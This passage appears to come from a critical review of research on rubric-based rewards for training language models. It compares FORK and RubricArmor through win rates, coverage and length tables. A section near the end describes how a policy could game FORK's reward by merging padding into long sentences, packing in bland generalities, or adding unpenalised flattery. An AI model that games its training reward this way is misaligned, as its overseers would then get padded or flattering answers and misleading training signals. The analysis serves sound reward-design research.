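On the rubric-free quality scales, FORK's answers scored 0.90 points higher than the starting model's for completeness and 0.60 higher for safety, but 1.09 lower for conciseness. Overall quality rose only from 4.94 to 5.20 out of 7. The paper reports that FORK's gain over the additive rewards was second largest for safety, at 1.67 points, but the difference between the scores it lists is 0.67, which makes safety one of the smaller gains.

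FORK's win rate was 2.6 points higher than the holistic policy's, but on about 1,400 test prompts that difference could easily be due to chance. Its clearer advantage was coverage, which was five points higher with answers of almost the same length. FORK did this without comparing answers with those of the starting model during training.

Ryu and colleagues tested different ways of combining precision and coverage.

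| Combination | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 26.2 | 55.3 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 |
| FORK, β = 1.25 | 35.8 | 49.0 |
| FORK, β = 2 | 35.5 | 43.6 |

The simple average raised coverage by less than four points over the starting model. It lets a policy earn a good reward by saying very little. One correct sentence with a coverage of 0.1 would score 0.55, while an answer with a precision of 0.5 and a coverage of 0.36 would score 0.43. The harmonic mean would give them 0.18 and 0.42.

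At $\beta = 1.25$, coverage matched that of the standard reward, and answers were about 4,400 characters long, 2.1 times shorter than with the standard reward. The abstract's claim of similar coverage fits this version best, but its 68.0% win rate comes from $\beta = 1, where coverage was three points lower than with the standard reward. Raising $\beta$ to 2 lowered precision without improving coverage. There were no repeated runs, so the choice between nearby values of $\beta$ is uncertain.

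Ryu and colleagues also tested whether necessity credit was better than asking the judge directly which units an answer needed. They deleted units in stages from 40 of the starting model's answers, beginning with those marked unnecessary. Coverage hardly fell until 40% of the units were gone with the credit method, but declined steadily with the direct question. The test favours the credit method, because the credits and coverage both come from the same rubric. For example, deleting the advice about rings would not lower coverage either.

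In training, the direct question led to answers of 4,312 characters and a win rate of 44.0%, compared with 3,533 characters and 68.0% for FORK. The direct question still did far better than the standard reward, so most of the benefit comes from penalising unnecessary and incorrect sentences in some way. It is less clear whether this requires a precision score. The researchers did not test a standard rubric reward with a simple deduction for length, which would have needed much less computation than splitting, matching and checking every sentence. The ProRubric experiments tested only a lower length limit, which still left answers long.

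### Different judging instructions

For a second comparison, Ryu and colleagues kept GPT-5.4 as the judge and used instructions from Rezaei and colleagues. The table includes two variants of FORK that replace the necessity test with written criteria for what a sentence should avoid.

| Training reward | RubricHub, first instructions (%) | RubricHub, second (%) | HealthBench, first (%) | HealthBench, second (%) |
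|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic preference | 65.4 | 80.8 | 71.6 | 89.4 |
| Direct question about necessity | 44.0 | 84.6 | 63.4 | 87.3 |
| Avoidance criteria written before training | 20.7 | 88.6 | 32.6 | 80.3 |
| Avoidance criteria written during training | 14.3 | 65.2 | 14.0 | 53.4 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 68.0 | 84.8 | 74.1 | 88.6 |

FORK and the holistic policy beat the starting model under both sets of instructions, so their improvement doesn't depend on one wording. However, the ranking among the rewards changes with the wording. FORK's lead over the direct question shrinks from 24 points to 0.2 on RubricHub prompts, and the holistic policy narrowly beats FORK on HealthBench. At $\beta = 1.25$, FORK won 89.3% on RubricHub prompts and 84.6% on HealthBench, so the best value of $\beta$ also depends on the test.

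The researchers left the additive rewards out of this second comparison because those rewards had such low win rates in the first. The standard policy's poor result is therefore well supported only for judges told to penalise padding.

### Results in science

The science runs compared fewer rewards, with neither a holistic judge nor OnlineRubrics. FORK used $\beta = 1.25$.

| Training reward | Mean length | Coverage (%) | Win rate (%) | ResearchQA coverage (%) | ResearchQA win rate (%) |
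|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2,673 | 27.3 | – | 48.3 | – |
| Standard rubric reward | 4,453 | 31.4 | 38.6 | 64.4 | 16.1 |
| Universal criteria added | 4,128 | 31.8 | 42.5 | 62.1 | 26.6 |
| FORK | 3,038 | 30.4 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 67.1 |

The average answer was well below the token limit in every run, so the lengths are easier to compare than in medicine. FORK's answers were 14% longer than the starting model's, while the standard reward's were 67% longer. On ResearchQA, FORK's shorter answers scored 5.5 points lower on coverage, a substantial loss for a reader who wants a full survey. GPT-5.4 was the only judge, and in the ProRubric experiments two other judges disagreed almost completely about whether rubric training improved science answers.

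Ryu and colleagues write that they removed ResearchQA prompts before training. But their dataset has 19,806 training and 2,201 test prompts, the same numbers as the dataset of Mahmoud and colleagues, who list ResearchQA among their sources. Some overlap with ResearchQA may therefore remain, although it would affect all the rewards in the table.

A sample answer shows how padding can introduce errors. The task is to calculate the work done by a force around a circle. The standard policy reaches the correct answer, $2\pi$, then adds a verification step that wrongly calls the force conservative. If that were true, the work would be zero. The policy gives a confused explanation of the conflict and keeps its original answer. The FORK policy stops after the calculation.

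### How a policy could exploit FORK

FORK counts sentences rather than words, so a policy can hide padding by writing longer sentences. In the burn example, the policy could drop the false claim about butter and turn sentences 5, 6 and 8 into clauses of the first four. All four sentences could then count as necessary and correct, and the reward would rise from 0.67 to 1.00, although the answer would be almost as long.

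One experiment suggests that this can happen. When Ryu and colleagues used the direct question about necessity and divided answers at line breaks instead of by sentence, the average length rose from 4,312 to 5,775 characters, and the win rate fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. A line can contain several sentences, so the policy could add text without adding units. FORK's sample answer about coughing, which has more than 700 words, includes a 69-word sentence that covers a doctor's visit, allergy testing, three types of medicine, a humidifier, drinking enough and avoiding smoke. The paper doesn't report average sentence length, so we can't tell from this one example whether FORK made sentences longer.

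The factual check discourages packing, since one mistake fails the whole unit. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being correct, a sentence with five claims passes only 59% of the time. Bland advice is much less likely to be wrong, so a policy could still pack sentences with safe generalities. Counting claims instead of sentences, or adding a mild penalty for words per unit, might prevent this, but the researchers didn't test either.

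The reward might not penalize formatting or flattery at all, such as extra headings or an opening compliment, because the judge discards headings and greetings before it calculates precision. The paper doesn't measure either habit. Its runs were also too short to show a habit that emerges as late as self-praise did in the CHERRL experiments.

A judge's mistakes about coverage can count twice. When the judge matches sentences to criteria, it is instructed to accept the earlier coverage verdicts, even where it would have decided differently. If it wrongly decides that a vague sentence meets a criterion, coverage rises and the sentence can also count as necessary. Necessity is difficult to judge even without this problem. The training judge's direct verdicts on necessity had a correlation of only 0.53 with those of the frontier models, compared with 0.85 for overall preferences.

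### Repairing the rubric before training

FORK changes the reward and leaves the rubric as it is. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, instead look for loopholes in the rubric before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, first prompts a language model to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. It then prompts the model to check the failure without seeing the rubric, and finally to revise the criteria to catch it. In a simple example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the city's name, so the repair adds a check on its location.

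The paper reports win rates with and without a correction for length or style, but not answer lengths. On AlpacaEval, training with the repaired rubrics raised a 3-billion-parameter policy's score by 8.7 points both before and after length correction. A 7-billion-parameter policy gained 11.9 points before correction but only 4.7 after it, which suggests that much of the uncorrected gain came from longer answers. With rubrics made by the *Chasing the Tail* method, the 7-billion-parameter policy gained 12.3 points before correction and 3.0 after it.

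The researchers reasonably call this indirect evidence against reward hacking. But they go too far in concluding that policies improve by completing the task properly "rather than by producing longer or more heavily formatted responses", since the correction removed more than half of the larger policy's gain. The repair process may also miss ordinary padding, because it accepts only defects that substantially harm the answer, and a few needless paragraphs might not qualify. Training on 2,000 prompts lasted only about 47 updates, so the policies had little time to find loopholes that the repairs missed.
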